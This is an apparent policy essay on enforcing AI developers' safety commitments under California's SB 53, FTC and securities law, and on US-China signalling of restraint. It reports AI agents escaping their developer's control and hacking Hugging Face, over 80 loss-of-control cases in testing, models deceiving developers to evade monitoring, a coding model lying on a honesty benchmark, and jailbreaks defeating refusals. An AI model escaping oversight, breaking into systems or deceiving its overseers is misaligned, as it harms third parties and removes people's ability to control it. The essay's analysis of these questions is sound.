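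A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the company's internal use of its models.

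Under SB 53, a company sets its own thresholds and safeguards. It can be penalized for breaking these commitments, but it is free to revise them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

The law also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, or whether a large developer follows its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A statement could be misleading even if it is literally true, and the state's lawyers might argue this about Anthropic's August statement on how much AI had sped up its research. But that statement matched the company's central estimate, so the exemption might well protect it.

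SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents are not known to have injured anyone when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so it is debatable whether SB 53 required a report. Reports are confidential, and the public will see only anonymised totals.

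Employees can make breaches easier to discover by reporting them. SB 53 forbids developers to punish or silence employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation or a substantial catastrophic danger. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents, and they don't cover disclosures to journalists. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

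Only the Attorney General can sue for the fines, which are at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in October was running at roughly $80 billion a year, which is $1 million in less than seven minutes. Lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An earlier draft, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, would have required annual outside audits from 2030. The technology industry had lobbied to weaken the bill, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

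The law may still deter breaches by making them easier to discover. The developer in the earlier example gains 30 by quietly dropping a safety rule and loses 100 in business if someone exposes it. If subpoenas and whistleblower protections raise the chance of exposure from 20 to 35 per cent, its expected loss of business rises from 20 to 35, so it will keep the rule. A fine of 1 adds only 0.35 to that loss. The law's effect therefore depends mostly on whether the Attorney General investigates and whether the promise is clear enough for an investigation to establish a breach.

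### The GPT-5.3-Codex accusation

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). The rating meant that OpenAI thought the model could meaningfully help someone cause real harm, and the framework required safeguards before the company could release such a model.

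OpenAI did install some safeguards. Its *Cyber Safety* describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using monitors that send high-risk traffic to a weaker model. These measures address misuse by people, but the dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, which should catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the requirement in the safety report published with the model. That report said the extra safeguards were necessary only if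 high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

| | The model lacked long-range autonomy | The model had long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' reading: high cyber risk is enough | Breach | Breach |
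| OpenAI's reading: both conditions must hold | No breach | Breach |

Under the critics' reading, the state would have to prove only that the model had the rating, which OpenAI itself had announced, and that the safeguards were missing. OpenAI's reading would also require the state to prove that the model had an ability nobody can reliably measure. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason to suspect that the newer model has the ability, but a judge might want more evidence than a benchmark ranking.

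OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity for sabotage. But Nathan Calvin, whose group Encode campaigns for AI regulation, found the documents unambiguous. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. She adds that OpenAI says in the safety report's introduction that it is "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledges on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

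OpenAI could also have easily avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release and publishing its reasons, which is all SB 53 requires of a company that wants to change a rule. By presenting its reading as a clarification, OpenAI avoided announcing that it had narrowed a requirement.

SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which might protect OpenAI's statements that it had complied. The law has no such exemption for failing to follow a framework. To decide whether OpenAI had followed its framework, a judge would have to choose between the two readings, and SB 53 does not require ambiguities to be read against the company that wrote the text. Lawmakers could add that requirement, which would give developers a reason to write clearly.

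The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over this release is known. The state may have agreed with OpenAI, lacked evidence or had other priorities. It may also have lacked expertise, since Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the office has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

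The question came up again after the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale use of models inside the company. An earlier decision about the February release might have settled part of that dispute.

Other frameworks have similar problems. Google's required new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated its Deep Think reasoning mode, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that the old evaluations applied, then that Google had carried out more. If it had, Google may have kept its promise, but outsiders couldn't check whether it had.

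Even when a safety threshold is an exact number, a developer can dispute which models it covers. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and argued that the threshold did not apply to a coding model.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

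California sued OpenAI later in the year, mainly under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September, and the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a broader demand for information about OpenAI's security incidents. He filed suit on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state bases its claims on its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community.

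The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and withholding details from investigators. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

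OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This is a reasonable complaint about whom the state chose to sue, since Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems, but it does not answer the allegation that OpenAI's descriptions of its testing were misleading. OpenAI has a better reply to the charge of secrecy, because it published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes. No court has ruled on these allegations.

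The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. At that rate, it would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation. OpenAI has more to fear from the state's other requests, which are that the court order it to change how it operates and to give up any profits it made through misconduct.

### What regulators and investors would have to prove

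The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, it must show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes Anthropic and OpenAI. It concerns unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). As of the next day, the agency had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). In October, it subpoenaed both companies for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their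 marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Its lawyers could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew.

Materiality will probably be the hardest element to prove when the promise concerns catastrophic risk, because few people who pay for a chatbot have read the developer's safety framework. Claims about the product's safety are easier to connect to a customer's choice. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe, according to the Florida Attorney General. Eight other states filed a consumer-protection suit in October. A bank that chose a supplier because of its published safety tests might also be a convincing witness.

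When the FTC first finds deception, it usually obtains an order about the company's future conduct, and it can seek large penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order on privacy. Breaking a voluntary promise can therefore become much more expensive after a company has been caught doing it once. The White House accord has no penalties of its own, but a company that falsely told customers it was following the accord might be committing a deceptive practice.

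Investors can also sue over false statements. Fraud rules already applied to private sales of shares, but Anthropic's listing on 19 November created a large group of public shareholders. Buyers can sue over a material falsehood or omission in the offering documents without proving that the company intended it. To sue over later statements, such as an essay by the chief executive, they must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. Courts usually presume reliance if the shares trade in an efficient market, because the price reflects what the company has said.

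| Route | Who sues | What they must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, broken framework | California's Attorney General | The framework required a step that the developer did not take | Ambiguous wording |
| SB 53, false statement | California's Attorney General | A material falsehood or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework | Exemption for reasonable statements in good faith |
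| Federal consumer law | FTC | A statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices | Few consumers choose a product by its framework |
| Securities law, offering documents | Buyers of the shares | A material falsehood or omission | Long lists of disclosed risks |
| Securities law, later statements | Investors who traded at the affected price | A material falsehood, knowledge or recklessness, reliance and a resulting loss | Proving what the speaker knew and what moved the price |

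The sums in a securities case could be much larger than SB 53's penalties. Anthropic sold 980 million shares. If a false safety claim in the offering documents had raised the price by $1, buyers could have overpaid by $980 million in total, nearly a thousand times the maximum SB 53 penalty for one violation.

But investors can recover only their own losses. Suppose Anthropic had secretly continued pretraining after announcing in November that it would wait until January. Shareholders might benefit from the faster progress, and they would have a case only if the truth came out and the shares fell. Securities law therefore offers little protection against a broken promise that endangers the public but benefits shareholders.

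The many warnings in Anthropic's prospectus also make it harder for investors to claim that nobody told them about a risk. The warnings do not protect the company completely, because describing an event as hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already happened. A federal appeals court allowed investors to sue both Alphabet and Facebook on that basis.

### Whether liability teaches companies to promise less

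The main objection to enforcing voluntary promises is that companies will respond by making weaker ones. The best evidence for this is that Anthropic, just before SB 53 took effect, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and left its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns on these issues, describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic could reply that a legal document should contain only what a company is sure it can do.

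The separation doesn't remove all liability for the voluntary policy. SB 53's duty to comply applies to the framework the law requires, but its ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have carried out a safeguard from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the state could still sue. The state would have a much weaker case if Anthropic openly decided not to carry out the safeguard.

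Liability is a poor explanation for Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for a year, starting before SB 53 passed, and Anthropic had kept the document containing the promise separate from its legal framework.

Legal liability can help the audience even if it leads some developers to weaken their promises, because the strong promises that remain are better evidence of care. Suppose a developer gains 6 in reputation from making a strong promise, and loses 20 from breaking it without liability or 80 with liability. A careful developer has a 2 per cent chance of breaking the promise and a careless one 10 per cent. Without liability, the careful developer gains 6 − 0.4 = 5.6 on average and the careless one gains 6 − 2 = 4, so both make the promise. With liability, the careful developer still gains 6 − 1.6 = 4.4, but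 the careless one would end up with 6 − 8 = −2, so only the careful developer makes the promise.

That works only if careful developers can be fairly confident of keeping their word. If nobody knows how to measure a dangerous ability, even a careful developer may face a 10 per cent chance of breaking a specific promise about it, and liability will discourage that developer from making one too. Careful and less careful developers may then both promise something like "appropriate safeguards", which they can hardly fail to provide. Liability therefore works best for steps that a company controls, such as running a named test before release or publishing the results. It is more likely to discourage useful promises about goals that depend on unsolved research.

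There appears to be no systematic comparison of developers' frameworks before and after January 2026. The available evidence is mixed. The AI Safety Index linked fuller frameworks in 2026 to legal deadlines, but it also recorded weaker promises to pause. A proper comparison would score every version of each framework by the same rules and include developers too small for SB 53's main duties. It would also have to separate the law's effect from that of the EU's code of practice, which requires its signatories to have similar frameworks.

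### Duties that do not depend on a promise

A law can limit the damage from weaker promises by setting some duties itself. Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball argues SB 53 is better because it leaves the details to companies. He says the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. Gallagher partly agrees, but objects to companies writing the rules the state judges them by. In accounting, a specialist nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. A similar system for AI could revise technical rules quickly without leaving them to the companies.

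New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them. But it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days, and it creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Developers can't avoid the deadline or the oversight by publishing a vaguer framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are still small sums for the companies involved.

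Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028, two years before the audits that California removed from its bill would have begun. Companies will have to undergo them whether or not they have promised to. Gallagher warns that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to follow. Audits could still catch developers that ignore their own rules.

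California may also add to developers' duties. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Newsom has signed two more bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI had opposed the law. OpenAI made the request a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, when tougher rules were already more likely, so the request is weaker evidence of its priorities than support for the law in 2025 would have been. Support for a rule that ambiguities in a framework are interpreted against the developer that wrote it would be more convincing, because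 OpenAI relied on such ambiguity in February.

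## What governments signal to rival states

Nobody can make the American or Chinese government show a rival what it is building, in the way that California can subpoena OpenAI. Each government has to judge the other from declarations, leaders' remarks, spending and trade policy. It may be unprepared if it trusts a reckless rival, or cut corners on safety to keep up if it distrusts a careful one.

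### Four summits and what followed them

Governments have held four major AI summits since 2023, and none of the resulting declarations is legally binding. At Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Later declarations gave less space to that danger and more to economic benefits and wider access.

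| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

American policy was consistent with the declaration the US signed at Bletchley, but later reversed. Two days before that summit, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Three weeks later his vice-president, JD Vance, warned the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The US endorsed the Delhi declaration a year later, but the text relied on voluntary measures, and the head of the American delegation told the summit there that his government rejected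 global governance of AI.

China has regulated generative AI since 2023, and companies must assess and register chatbots before offering them to the public. Those rules mostly cover what chatbots tell Chinese users, so they are weak evidence of how the government would handle a model that escaped its developer's control. Neither country's signatures would have helped a rival much in predicting that country's policy.

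### How both governments answered the appeal to slow down

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He also asked the American government not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

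Chinese officials responded mainly to the second request. According to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Trump rejected the appeal the same day for the opposite reason, calling efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the US. On 26 September, the day after Xi Jinping's state visit ended (covered in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), Trump said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes".

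The Chinese complaint has some merit. If both countries slow down equally and only one of them can buy the best chips, the country that is ahead stays ahead. Amodei would answer that democracies need that lead in order to be cautious, which is unlikely to persuade a government he describes as a grave danger. But a Chinese government that had no wish to slow down on any terms would also have reason to make this complaint. Chinese and American leaders both tend to describe AI as most dangerous when someone else controls it. A day before Guo spoke, a senior security official had published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back others.

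Trump's reaction made it obvious that Amodei does not speak for the American government, but Chinese analysts may still connect him with it. Research cited by Patell and Guest, whose paper on reassurance is discussed below, found that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing system as an extension of American state power.

### The dialogue announced in September

The United States and China were already negotiating. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and kept chip controls out of the discussion. Five days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident-reporting channel in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*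 (2026).

China's version was nearly identical, but called the technology AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts together. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects" the American wording, but did not confirm Trump's account. The episode is a reason to be careful with one leader's account of what another said in private, though the name hardly matters.

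Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways in the same interview, once as covering "any military decisions" and once as requiring only that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An army could satisfy the second version by having one general approve an attack and letting software choose every target.

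VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carries a line from China's state news agency in which Xi says the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", but the line does not mention weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had affirmed in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more decisions, but without a written text, each side has less basis for holding the other to it.

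In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to use their AI dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). By late November, neither government was known to have announced that the channel was working.

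Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that for the channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on which ones are serious enough to pass on. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be likely to trigger a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, the American government might not have had to tell China about the attack on Hugging Face, but under Triolo's it might have had to if the agents had reached a Chinese website.

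### What each government could infer about the other

A statement is informative only if a government with different intentions would have been less likely to make it. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that the American government would accept real limits on its own AI programme. They expect a government willing to accept limits to praise human control 90 per cent of the time, and an unwilling one to do so 85 per cent of the time. Praise should therefore raise their estimate only to about 31 per cent. A willing government might invite foreign inspectors into a data centre 60 per cent of the time, and an unwilling one 10 per cent. An invitation alone should raise the estimate from 30 to 72 per cent.

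Most of what the two leaders have said in favour of human control is no more believable than the praise. Trump's refusal to slow AI development is more believable, because a president trying to lull a rival would have kept quiet about it. At the Shenzhen summit he again opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Chinese officials can reasonably conclude that he will not slow American AI to reassure them, and that the United States would not match a Chinese slowdown.

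The American government has acted consistently with those words. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The restrictions cost American companies sales, so they are good evidence that the government wants to keep its lead, though not of what it would do with that lead. Chinese officials will also have noticed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Whatever the Pentagon's stated reasons, a rival could suspect that it wanted to keep the option of weapons that attack without human involvement.

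American officials have a similar problem judging China's intentions from its statements. Xi said at the White House in September that both countries must keep AI under human control, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. A government that is behind in AI has reason to say this whatever it intends, because limits on the most advanced systems would bind the leader first. China's conduct is more informative. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy, because China is trying to build its own chip industry. Giving up useful chips suggests that the government expects a long competition and doesn't trust the US to keep supplying them, but it doesn't show whether China's plans for AI are peaceful or aggressive.

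### Why a leading state would want to reassure its rivals

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers whether a rival that expects the worst might attack first, rather than just build AI faster. The paper starts from the claim that very powerful AI might give the US a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could prevail over other states in every kind of contest, indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this is technically possible, but a government that believed it might fear for its country's survival, and might go to war while it still had a chance.

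Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten the survival of other states, even with AI that would make it easy. The US would have to convince other states of that decision before it had such AI. They answer the objection that this is a concession to adversaries by arguing that the US would benefit too, since a war with a major power would be extremely damaging even if the US won. During the Cold War, American planners sometimes gave up the means of winning a nuclear war to make one less likely.

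Their model has two players. State A is ahead in AI, and it is either restrained or aggressive. Only A knows which. First A sends a signal. Then State B decides whether to attack. If B waits, A gains the decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it against B. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

- c is what each side loses in an early war.
- V_D is what an aggressive A gains by dominating B. A restrained A gains nothing from it.
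- V_B is what B loses if A dominates it, which is more than c.
- m is the size of A's signal, such as the penalty for breaking a promise.

If B waits and A leaves B alone, both get 0.

Let c = 10, V_D = 50 and V_B = 100, and suppose A signals by incurring a sunk cost. A restrained A would accept a sunk cost of up to 10, because that is what it loses in a war. An aggressive A would accept up to 60, because avoiding the war saves it 10 and lets it gain 50 later. An aggressive state will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would. This reverses Spence's condition that the signal must be harder for the insincere, which is why Patell and Guest conclude that sunk costs cannot demonstrate restraint. Installment costs cannot demonstrate it either, for the same reason.

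Tied hands work differently because A pays only if it breaks its word. An aggressive A that has promised restraint gets 50 − m by breaking the promise and 0 by keeping it, so it keeps the promise if

V_D ≤ m

With a penalty of 60, an aggressive A would be 10 worse off if it broke the promise. B still can't tell which kind of state it faces, since both kinds make the promise and keep it. But B doesn't need to know, because the penalty restrains even an aggressive A.

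A promise can also separate the two kinds of state, but only under the unusual condition that an aggressive A dislikes leaving its advantage unused even more than it dislikes an early war, perhaps because it expects B to catch up. Suppose it would lose 15 by holding back, and the penalty for breaking a promise is 65. It then loses 15 whether it keeps the promise or breaks it, but only 10 by fighting now, so it refuses to promise. B correctly concludes that A is aggressive and attacks. B can therefore always tell which kind of state A is, but war breaks out whenever A is aggressive.

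| Kind of cost | How the US might use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Promise publicly to respect other states' sovereignty, and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike | The penalty may be far smaller than the gain |
| Sunk | Spend heavily now on making AI systems obey published rules | An aggressive government would spend the money too |
| Installment | Keep up that spending for years | The same |
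| Reducible | Keep many AI chips in another country, which can seize them if the US attacks | The US might retake the chips or stop needing them |

Patell and Guest find reducible costs among the more promising signals, because the loss doesn't depend on anyone being outraged. In the chip example, American companies could keep using the deposited chips remotely, so the chips could stay abroad indefinitely. If the deposit had a return date, an aggressive government could simply wait until then. In their model, though, the state making the deposit also loses it if its rival attacks anyway, so it has to trust the rival a little before it can earn the rival's trust.

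### Gains that grow and leaders who change

The condition V_D ≤ m compares a penalty that A sets today with a gain it might collect years later. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If the gain from domination grows from 50 to 500 as AI improves, a penalty of 60 no longer deters an aggressive A, which would still gain 440. The penalty may also shrink. A deposit worth a tenth of the American economy would be a serious loss now, but much less serious if AI made the economy ten times as large. Other states might also lose the ability to punish a country that no longer needed their trade or alliances.

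The type shift problem is that A itself may change. Voters replace presidents, and a leader who is moderate among equals may become less so when nobody can resist. Suppose B believes A's promise today but thinks there is a probability p that A will have become aggressive by the time it has the advantage, and that the penalty won't hold it back. Waiting then costs B p × V_B on average, and fighting costs c, so B waits only if

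p ≤ c / V_B

With c = 10 and V_B = 100, B will tolerate at most a 10 per cent chance that its rival turns aggressive. If the chance of such a turn is 4 per cent at each presidential election, over three elections it is about 11.5 per cent. That exceeds B's limit, so B attacks, even though its rival has so far done nothing wrong. If B sees domination as ten times worse, it will tolerate only a 1 per cent chance.

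These conditions are strict partly because A's decisive advantage is certain in the model. Patell and Guest think real governments would be much less certain, which makes reassurance easier. If B believed there was only a one-in-five chance that A would ever get such an advantage, its expected loss from waiting would be a fifth as large, and it would tolerate a 50 per cent chance of A turning aggressive. Modest measures could then be enough to keep B from attacking. B might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case A's promise would only have to last until then.

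The model can't be used to measure p, but recent history gives foreign governments some reason to think it is not small. The American rules on reporting safety tests lasted less than 15 months. A Chinese official in 2023 could have judged Biden's intentions correctly and still been wrong about American policy in 2025. Legislation would be harder to reverse than an executive order, though Patell and Guest warn that lawmakers must word it carefully. One earlier bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered a first strike by AI-designed weapons, which could take an hour and involve no soldiers.

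### Removing the option

If no penalty is large enough, A could try to make domination impossible. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. A government that has tied its hands can still break its promise and accept the penalty, whereas a foreclosure guarantee would make the promise impossible to break. If B were sure the guarantee worked, it wouldn't matter how much A stood to gain from domination or who became its next president.

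The US could guarantee that its AI systems lack certain abilities, such as designing radically new weapons, or that they would refuse to use those abilities even on the government's orders. It could also build "active shields", weapons that fire only after their sensors confirm an attack. A missile that disables itself when it enters a particular country's airspace would be simpler, because it only has to detect its location. An active shield would have to determine who started a war, and both sides would have reason to try to fool it.

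Developers cannot yet reliably make a model refuse forbidden requests, as the many successful jailbreaks show. Even if they could, a rival state would have to verify that the systems it knows about are harmless and that there are no others. Verifying that there are no others is harder, since ruling out a secret data centre might require tracking most of the computing power in the country. Even a harmless system could help scientists make discoveries that someone else turned into weapons, or help engineers build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider systems that pass their limits on to every successor, but note that this would also make mistakes difficult to correct.

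Politics is also an obstacle, because a government that would not slow its companies down is unlikely to give up weapons it might want. Patell and Guest accept that such measures are far outside current policy and that it is not obvious the US should adopt them. They suggest starting with a combination of weaker measures, including continued diplomacy. Most statements made in talks are easy to make and not binding, but regular meetings would at least let each side notice when the other's aims were changing.

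### Whether voters punish a broken promise to a rival

Tied hands work as a signal only if somebody penalises the government for breaking its word. The best-known evidence that voters impose this penalty concerns threats. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz gave more than a thousand American adults a story about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version the president stayed out, and in another he threatened to push back the invaders by force and then stayed out. The outcome for the victim was the same, but about 49 per cent disapproved of the president who made the empty threat, compared with about 33 per cent for the one who made no threat. When asked why, many of those who disapproved of the empty threat said the president had damaged the country's credibility.

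Those 16 percentage points are a real political loss, but they come from people reacting to an imaginary president with no party, in a story that left out everything else voters care about. Historical research has also found little trace of audience costs in real crises, which is another reason not to take the number literally.

For audience costs to make promises of AI restraint credible, voters would have to punish a president who reassures a rival and then attacks it, not only one who backs down from a threat. Takei (2025), whom Patell and Guest cite, concluded from a survey experiment that audience costs can make assurances credible too. The result matters because breaking a promise to an adversary may look shrewd rather than cowardly, so assurances might have seemed less binding than threats.

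Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would object if breaking the promise seemed to benefit the United States, and they don't expect this penalty to be enough on its own. In the model, a 16-point fall in approval would deter a president only if it outweighed everything the president expected to gain from permanent dominance. Audience costs are more useful for smaller promises, such as reporting an AI incident to China within a day, because a government gains little by breaking them. Xi faces no competitive elections, so the credibility of a Chinese promise would have to depend on the opinion of party elites, nationalist feeling or the reaction of other states.

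### Whether proof of good intentions leaves room for caution

Distrust would do most of its harm well before any war. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that developers and armies cut corners because they fear that others are doing so. Better evidence that others mean no harm would give them "more breathing room on safety", since it is easier to be cautious when others are known to be.

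Suppose two countries each get 10 if both are careful. A country that races gets 6 whatever the other does, and one that is careful while the other races gets 0. A country then does better by being careful if it thinks the chance that the other will be careful is more than 60 per cent. If both put that chance at 70 per cent, both are careful. If they become more suspicious and their estimates fall to 50 per cent, both race and get 6 instead of 10, although neither wanted a race.

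The same example shows how talk of a race could start one. When Bessent says that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, a Chinese official has reason to lower the estimate. Xi has described the competition as each side trying to catch up with the other, without winners and losers. That description is less alarming, but it also suits the side that is behind. Gentler language alone would probably not change much, because both governments can see the chip controls and the spending.

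Brundage's argument also depends on what the countries want. If racing against a careful rival were worth 12 instead of 6, each country would race even if it were sure the other was careful. Reassurance would then only make cheating more attractive, and the two would need an agreement with inspections and penalties. Trump's remarks fit this second case better, since he presents a slower America as an opportunity for China. But he may only doubt that China would slow down too, and evidence could reduce that doubt.

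Attempts to reassure can also backfire. Patell and Guest point out that if the Pentagon tightened its rules for secret AI weapons, a rival might conclude that such weapons were close and speed up its own programme. They think the benefit probably outweighs this risk, because a change of rules is only weak evidence of a breakthrough. A sudden and expensive measure would be stronger evidence, but under their model a sceptical rival would need that kind of measure to be reassured.

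The main practical objection to providing evidence of harmless intent is that it can give away secrets. Brundage accepts that such evidence may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. Anthropic withheld some information even from METR, which it had invited, and a government would presumably show a rival's inspectors much less. A full account of how a model and its safeguards work could help the rival copy the model or help someone get around the safeguards.

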